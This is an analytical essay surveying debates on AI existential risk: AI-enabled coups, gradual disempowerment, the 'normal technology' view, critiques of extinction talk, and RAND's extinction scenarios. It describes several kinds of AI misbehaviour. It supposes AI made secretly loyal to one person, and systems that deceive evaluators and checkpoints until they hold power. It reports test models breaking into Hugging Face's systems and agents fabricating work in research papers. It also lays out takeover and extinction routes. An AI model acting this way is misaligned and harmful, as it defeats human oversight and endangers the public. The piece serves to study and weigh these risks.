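Dictators depend on other people, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in an established democracy. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. If such systems became as efficient as the human brain, an AI company might be able to run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, compared with a present world workforce of about 3.5 billion.

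The authors identify three ways in which this could help someone seize power:

- Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them. For example, a government in a hurry might buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- AI could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Those systems would do the same to their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons.
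- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons or hack into the army's robots. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Good alignment would not remove the risk, because developers could align AI systems to one person's wishes. Misalignment might make things worse, because misaligned systems could easily take power from people who had used AI to seize it. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that these people would have to trust the AI and would have few humans left to keep it in check.

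*AI-Enabled Coups* assumed AI capabilities far beyond those of 2025. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that AI with strong hacking skills already reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. It also predicts that other companies, and eventually open models, will catch up quickly. That would make it harder for anyone to monopolize the best AI, but would give many more groups the means to attempt a smaller attack.

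A coup in one country, however brutal, is not a risk to humanity as a whole if other countries stay free or the regime eventually falls. Forethought's argument therefore needs two further steps. Rapid progress in AI would have to let the leading country dominate all the others, and its rulers would have to use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Each step makes the outcome less likely than a coup alone. But if both happened and 1,000 people ended up in charge, eight million others would have lost their freedom for every person who gained power. A permanent world dictatorship would threaten humanity even though its rulers benefited, just as a pandemic does even if a few people profit from it. This argument doesn't establish a risk of extinction, since rulers who wanted subjects would have a reason to keep some people alive.

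### What history, economics and social media can show

States that rely on oil revenue are the most common historical analogy for gradual disempowerment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, mentions Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. A government that relied on AI revenue might similarly lose its incentive to look after people.

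The comparison with oil states makes it plausible that citizens' influence depends partly on their economic usefulness. It doesn't show that this influence must disappear, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Losing a political voice doesn't have to mean poverty either, since many citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little say in government but are well off. Because people still rule all of these countries, they are evidence that power could pass to a small elite, but not that all humans could lose it.

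Duvenaud's analogy is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. The analogy is a useful warning against assuming that today's owners will automatically own the future, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose out, because the people who got rich in the aristocrats' place were also human.

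*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that human wages may vanish but argues that people could still receive the income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, companies can keep making more copies until the wages barely cover the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. This points to extreme inequality among humans. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems owned wealth themselves, or managed it for owners who no longer checked what the systems did with it.

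A calculation of Christiano's shows how such a loss might begin. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* quotes it. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future, while humans control 99% and spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI's share of influence would be

1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 9%

Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, because people can copy whatever strategy the AI uses. If instead AI-controlled wealth grew by 30% a year and human wealth by 20%, the AI-controlled share would rise from 1% to more than half in about 57 years. The models show that the argument depends on the human share continuing to fall rather than levelling off, but they can't establish that it would.

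In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage on social media became more likely to express it again. They think chatbots might have stronger effects of this kind because they can tailor replies to each user and remember what that user accepted before. For example, someone might repeatedly ask a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer could be reasonable by itself while the conversations together made the person more isolated.

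Li and colleagues present their comparison as a guide to what researchers should measure in chatbots, and do not claim that repeated use is harmful. In one study of adolescents, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Even if repeated chatbot use were harmful, the harms Li and colleagues discuss are narrower views, weaker judgement and lost privacy, which are far less severe than the collapse of civilization.

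*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has a similar gap. It looks for signs of disempowerment in how people actually use language models, and describes the kind that worries Kulveit and his co-authors as more permanent, structural and pervasive. The two kinds could be linked if teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but still outcompete teams without AI. The effects on individuals would then spread through the economy.

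### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* mainly objects that well-aligned AI would warn people. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. None of them would want to lose power, and they could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser what was coming. Competition could still push them towards losing power, but there are few enough of them to negotiate, with AI to help. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as convincing only when it involves misaligned AI or leaves power with a small human elite. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

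It also questions whether giving decisions to AI would be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a wiser, well-aligned system decide could be a grave mistake.

In a LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that AI advisers that give people what they want will not make them wiser, and calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An obedient assistant will respect a person's wish not to question a cherished belief or think about the distant future, even if that person ends up miserable or dead. Developers could build an assistant that pushed people towards wiser choices, but people would then have less control over it. Another participant answers that some people would listen to good advice and keep their influence, and that if only 1% did, humanity's control over the future might fall a hundredfold but not disappear.

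So the dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. In an ordinary sense, a system is aligned if it does what its users ask today, and gradual disempowerment could happen with millions of such systems. Disempowerment is much harder to imagine if the systems reliably protect what people would want if they understood the consequences.

Critics have also asked for a concrete story. A participant in the LessWrong discussion wondered what would stop a politician from winning with the slogan that everyone is starving "while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to construct a better story for the other side. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future risks. People who let AI pursue its own aims gain relative to other people and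 adopt ideologies that justify it, while humanity's total share shrinks. The critique describes this story as more convincing than expected, but objects that it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years, when millions of AI researchers might well fix the problem in that time.

Duvenaud concedes part of the objection. When Wiblin suggested that the profits from AI would flow back to its human owners, Duvenaud said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever. He worries that they would be owners in name only, living off a vast economy they neither ran nor understood, with no guarantee that anyone would keep respecting their property rights. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%, but that estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely,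 gradual disempowerment is only partway along when alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

### Voters, protest and changing tastes

People might also notice that they were losing influence and vote to stop it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, then find that competition with other countries prevents them from doing so. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. He also thinks that if 30–40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might keep order by restricting their freedom.

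Voting works even less well if people don't feel that they have lost anything. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so a slow shift caused by AI would seem to them like a change in what they want. They might never oppose it through elections or boycotts. This problem is serious, but the claim is hard to test because people could be content with either a good outcome or a very bad one. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is more hopeful about culture, and predicts that people who use AI in ways that harm them will do visibly badly and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

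The most detailed criticism of 2026 is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The public reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 suggests that people can become alarmed about AI well before they have lost power to it.

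But opposition may not make the future safer. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as a bank can fail when customers who wrongly believe it is bankrupt all withdraw their money. Jedlička's historical comparisons are meant to suggest possibilities, and they don't show whether resistance would succeed. But they are a reason not to assume that human power would decline smoothly.

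### Measuring lost influence

A loss of human influence is harder to recognise than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki measure influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence). They admit that placing a society on this scale requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A single score also does not show how influence is distributed. A world in which everyone has a little influence might get the same score, such as 0.3, as one in which ten people have nearly all of it.

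The argument distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. People under military occupation, for example, might have almost no influence but a good chance of regaining it. If a country were quickly handing its work to AI, its people might still have plenty of influence but a poor chance of keeping it.

Kulveit and his co-authors propose tracking how much influence humans and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics. Economists can already measure some of this, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them. If both fell sharply while public services and civil liberties did not decline, that would be evidence against the argument that states look after people because they need people's work. If services and liberties declined too, the argument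 would look stronger, though the decline wouldn't show that the loss was permanent.

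## The case that AI's dangers will stay narrower

Many people who study AI expect it to do serious damage without threatening humanity as a whole. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they warn that AI could worsen inequality, destroy jobs in some occupations and help authoritarian governments. But they see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

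Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so it is compatible with some alarming estimates. If AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone, which would fit Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", the median future could still look just as they describe. To show that the dangers are bounded, they need reasons to think the worst outcomes are very unlikely. Their arguments about adoption and power are the main ones that might provide those reasons.

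### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Inventions can come quickly, but they think most benefits and harms come from use, which spreads only as fast as organisations can change.

Electricity is the main precedent for this argument. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factory owners benefitted substantially only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

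Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error on the road. Good test scores don't always mean a system is ready for real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it can practise law, since the parts of a lawyer's job that need judgement are also the hardest to grade.

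This is a good argument against sudden mass unemployment but a much weaker one against misuse, because a criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to reorganise a company before using it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this weakness in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They rely on a separate argument for misuse, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

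Slow adoption also gives little protection against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. They did limited damage, but a much more capable system could presumably do more.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to grow indefinitely, but they deny that power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, has to grow with them. They argue that people today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools, and that AI is another such tool.

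A loss of control requires capable AI systems to gain power and then act against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about keeping such systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment to keep powerful systems from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting the power that AI gains. A company can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. Simpler and more reliable AI can monitor more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

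Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give much power to a machine like Bostrom's, which turns the world into paperclips. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass such early tests and misbehave only once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect it.

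Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and the astronomers were right to keep measuring until they settled the question. Calling a risk speculative describes the kind of uncertainty involved and doesn't make the risk small in the meantime.

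Much depends on whether AI can become more capable than people who are themselves using AI. It already has in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few real-world tasks are like chess, and they expect that two in particular are not: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed trained teams at either, this part of their case would be much weaker. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive of superintelligence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they trace the whole debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. But I. J. Good had already described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true.

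The argument about power has two gaps. People with AI are stronger than AI alone only if the AI on their side is trustworthy, and a flaw in a widely used model could affect both the attacking system and the systems meant to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and its dynamics differ from those of civilian AI. This is a large exception, since armies have unusually strong reasons to hand power to machines.

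### Resilience or restriction

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They give the example of a fraudster who uses a model to write emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. The model can't distinguish such an email from ordinary marketing, so it can't reliably refuse to write it. Spam filters and secure browsers can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the email. Likewise, a laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous genetic material provides protection even if the buyer had help from AI.

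They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would fail badly. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and there is no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If only a few companies could build advanced models, one flaw might affect every product that relied on them. In their reply to Thompson, they estimate that models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones.

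Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the precedent of automated tools that, for years, have found security flaws in software on a scale no unaided person could match. The tools were free to everyone, and they ended up mainly helping defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major websites. They don't expect this one to go smoothly by default either, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

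A delay of a few months could still help. Suppose a hospital group needs two years to repair its software after a dangerous hacking ability first appears in a leading model, and criminals get a free model with the same ability after six months. The hospitals are then exposed for 18 months. A restriction that held the free model back for another six months would cut this to 12. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restrictions may help in the short run, but they worry that governments would keep expanding them, perhaps until every new model needed a licence, and neglect the repairs. They say governments have so far done little to build resilience.

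The two strategies can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, which anyone can download and run, because they spread power and let more people defend themselves. They acknowledge that the same policy could make a superintelligence harder to control. Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving a shock to repair the damage, so it is better suited to a global catastrophe than to a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

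### What changed by November 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL and restated the view. They called advanced AI "transformative". That is less of a concession than it may seem, because the 2025 essay had already used the word for electricity and expected AI to transform the economy eventually. The larger changes are elsewhere:

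| Question | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will capabilities improve? | Progress in methods has been rapid, but benchmarks encourage too much optimism | They will probably keep improving quickly |
| Could AI automate AI research? | Perhaps, but a gradual increase in automation is more likely | The possibility is serious enough to test regularly |
| What sets the pace of social change? | Adoption, which takes decades | Human and organisational change, with no number of years given |
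| Can existing institutions cope? | Existing controls already give several layers of protection | Institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform |
| What is the main defence? | Resilience | Resilience, with alignment as one part of a wider set |

Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves between two groups. The first, in which they include many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants to fit AI into them. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would accept this and ask how to make trials faster.

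Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most such forecasts, and they want to test the claims and get early warning of AI's effects. They see "a growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The AI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had a checkable task, since a computer can verify a proof. Deciding which question is worth asking, or when to abandon a failing idea, is much harder to score.

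Kapoor's team tested this with a method called shadow evaluation, described in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from Nature. The team gave a system based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do its own research and write a paper. It ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications, but it settled on hypotheses too early, reviewed itself too leniently and left much of its time and computing power unused. The people who wrote the original papers gave it 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other.

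Other tests in October 2026 had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as useful as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records.

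These are fairly strong reasons to doubt that AI could run a research programme alone in autumn 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because a single round of tests doesn't show how fast the scores are rising, and Kapoor's team used only two papers. AI could also speed up research a great deal while people still chose the questions. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task. The company still described humans as central to the work.

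### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the warnings themselves. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular arguments of this kind, starting with the argument that the warnings are a distraction. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

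Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so while playing dangers down. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts. (A year later, California did enact a law on catastrophic risks, SB 53.) Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still getting funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible.

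Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were considerably more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

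The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't push other worries out of people's minds, but they don't measure the effect on budgets and laws. A participant can say that both dangers are very worrying, whereas a minister can't spend the same £10 million on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. The British government made such a choice in 2025, when it put crime and national security ahead of bias at its renamed AI Security Institute.

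A critic's best answer to Swoboda and colleagues is that they make the wrong comparison, because attention to present harms may have grown since 2022 and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Nobody has measured that difference, and it would be difficult to do. But even if talk of extinction has held back attention to present harms, that is no reason to think the danger of extinction is small.

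### Human frailty

According to the second argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses, such as a designer's carelessness, a user's recklessness or a regulator's conflict of interest. Reducing those weaknesses would therefore reduce existential risk. There are already good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

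Swoboda and colleagues object to the argument's last step because someone who wants to prevent the most dangerous mistakes may need to study extreme scenarios to find out which mistakes those are. They also question its starting point, since several research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their work. A defender can reply that failing to foresee this is itself a human weakness, but by that standard every technological disaster comes from human weakness, and the premise becomes uninformative. Finally, people may not be able to overcome their limitations well enough, especially if they get only one chance. They conclude that the argument is right about many serious risks but doesn't show that research on the extreme ones is unnecessary.

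The critic could answer by asking for a safeguard that only research on doomsday scenarios would have produced. Testing, liability and limited access all come from ordinary engineering and law. Tests for deception are perhaps the best candidate, since few people who hadn't thought about takeover would look for a system that behaves well only until it has power. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such tests are already a standard part of evaluating powerful models. If so, a critic can accept the defender's claim that the extra research was worth funding and still argue that it has largely served its purpose.

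### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

The third argument is that even if a superintelligence could be dangerous, people would have several chances to stop it. They could decline to build it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends. They could keep control of the electricity and computer chips it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Blake Richards and three co-authors add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it depended on people for electricity and chips.

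Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints would be of almost no use once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, copy itself to other computers and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and then agree to stop. New models have surprised their developers, and when signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

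Here the critic has a stronger answer. The superintelligence that Swoboda and colleagues describe gets past every later checkpoint more or less by definition. Real systems would arrive with uneven abilities, and each would have to earn access to money, machinery or weapons by performing well with less. Suppose a dangerous system faces five such decisions and each has an even chance of stopping it. If the chances are independent, the system gets past all five with a probability of

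0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that checkpoints fail independently. A system that deceives its first examiners may deceive the rest in the same way, and competitive pressure that leads one company to skip a check will give others a reason to skip it too. In the extreme case, where one deception works at every checkpoint, the probability stays at 50%. Checkpoints help most when they fail for different reasons, for example when an outside auditor inspects a model with tools its developer doesn't use.

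### Whether there will be time to adapt

People who think that AI threatens humanity as a whole can reply that events in 2026 have weakened the assumption of slow change. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and that the speed of adoption would remain important to track. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky judged in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

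The argument that there is no hurry has held up less well. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to deal with more urgent harms first because there was "plenty of time" to align superintelligence. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's multi-hour research tasks.

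Slow institutions are also a problem for the defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If a hospital takes years to adopt a useful AI system, it will probably take years to adopt better security, while attackers can use a new model the day it appears. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared expecting policy to keep up with AI to asking trees for military aid. Amodei's company is helping to set the pace of AI, but Kapoor and colleagues also now call for "dramatic institutional change", which suggests that they don't expect existing institutions to adapt in time by themselves.

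The two sides can agree on some of what should be done. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on noisy or unusual data, and others covered deliberate attacks, monitoring and control. Many of the methods in these papers could make both a present-day medical system and a far more powerful agent safer. The review leaves out most of the unpublished work at AI companies and on online forums, where concern about extinction is more common, so it can't show how the whole field divides its effort. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, that present harms can build up into an existential one, is another reason to work on both kinds of harm.

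Narayanan and Kapoor likewise list policies they think would help whether or not superintelligence is coming, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. Whether to release models openly is much harder to agree on. Releasing powerful models spreads their benefits and strengthens defenders if AI remains a normal technology, but if it doesn't, a released model could be dangerous, and nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it.

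## Scenario studies of whether AI could cause human extinction

Disputes about how AI might gain power and how quickly people could adapt don't settle whether an AI system that set out to kill everyone could physically succeed. In scenario studies of this question, researchers assume a capable and hostile AI, consider the means it might use, and ask whether any of them could leave nobody alive. They take extinction literally. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and a disaster that killed almost all of them would not count. The researchers don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a system.

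In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scenario study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, a scientist, wrote it with Lathrop, an engineer, and Moon, a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explained that they started out sceptical and tried to prove themselves wrong. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this, but because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that might well kill everyone would not be enough unless someone could show that it would.

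### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

The team examined three technologies that people often name as threats to human survival. It reached a different verdict on each, as quotations from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) show:

| Technology | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few warheads for so dispersed a population | No plausible way to cause extinction |
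| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
| Geoengineering | Enormous production that nobody must notice | A true extinction threat, but with no clear role for AI |

RAND concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the years of cold and darkness that might follow. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Climate modellers disagree about how severe the effects would be. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would leave about three billion alive. Another team expects much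 less smoke and milder effects.

RAND was more worried about disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, but RAND thought a pathogen could probably be engineered to have a lethality close to 100%. It would be hard to infect everyone, though, because communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in each one.

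RAND's clearest route to extinction was geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale. RAND doubted that ordinary global warming could end the species, since survivors could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave no habitable place on Earth. RAND called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute. The scenario is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, and governments have reason to watch production of these gases whether or not AI becomes dangerous.

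### The arithmetic of survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. If a disaster reaches a share *r* of humanity and kills a share *d* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is

8 billion × (1 − r × d)

Every extra nine in the death rate cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten:

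| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Reducing humanity to a few thousand people would mean killing all but about one in two million. A highly lethal threat would also have to reach almost everyone to do this. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of humanity would leave 80 million people alive.

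Whether 800,000 survivors could secure the future of the species also depends on where they are. If they were scattered evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor and London about 900. Many of them might never find each other, or might die for lack of food and medicine. If they instead lived in places the disease had missed, they would still have their families, farms and boats.

RAND acknowledged that a much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster. An AI that combined several kinds of attack wouldn't need any one of them to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise considers a combination of threats a more plausible cause of extinction than any single threat, but still calls extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together.

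### What the AI would need

RAND identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction in these scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four capabilities. Today's AI depends on people to run and repair power stations and data centres, so a system that killed those people would probably stop working before it had killed everyone else. People would also have some warning, because machines that could maintain a whole industrial economy would be hard to miss. Still, Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction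 would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

The requirement of an objective to cause extinction is the most open to dispute. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for the three technologies RAND examined, since making any of them deadly enough took deliberate effort. But the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction involves indifference. A misaligned system might change the environment on a huge scale for its own purposes, much as engineers flood a valley without wanting to drown the animals in it. RAND didn't test this scenario, so its study can't show that extinction requires intent.

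ÓhÉigeartaigh's review also shows how little evidence there is for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. Researchers have used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. No such record exists for advanced AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI over the coming century, and warns that figures like this contain some guesswork. Ord was in fact estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which people might survive, but ÓhÉigeartaigh says at the outset that the review may use the two terms interchangeably.

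Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people highly value its expected benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. This conclusion depends on how one weighs benefits against risks, which calculations about warheads and survivors can't determine. The practical advice is less controversial: reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research.

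### If the AI already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in June 2025 that RAND had examined the wrong sequence of events. It argued that an AI seeking power would first take control, which requires far fewer deaths, rather than start by trying to kill everyone. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

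An AI with lasting control would have no deadline and wouldn't need a single weapon capable of killing everyone. Suppose the population under its rule shrank by 3% a year. After *t* years, the number of people left would be

8 billion × 0.97ᵗ

which falls to about 8,000 after some 450 years. No year in that period would look like the end of the world. Isolated communities, the main obstacle in RAND's pandemic scenario, would offer little protection if the AI could search for them for centuries.

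Rotterdam is better evidence for the claim about control than for the claim about extinction. The occupiers wanted Dutch industry and labour, and most of the population survived the war. But they also murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. They could kill on that scale only because they controlled the country, and their aims determined whom they killed.

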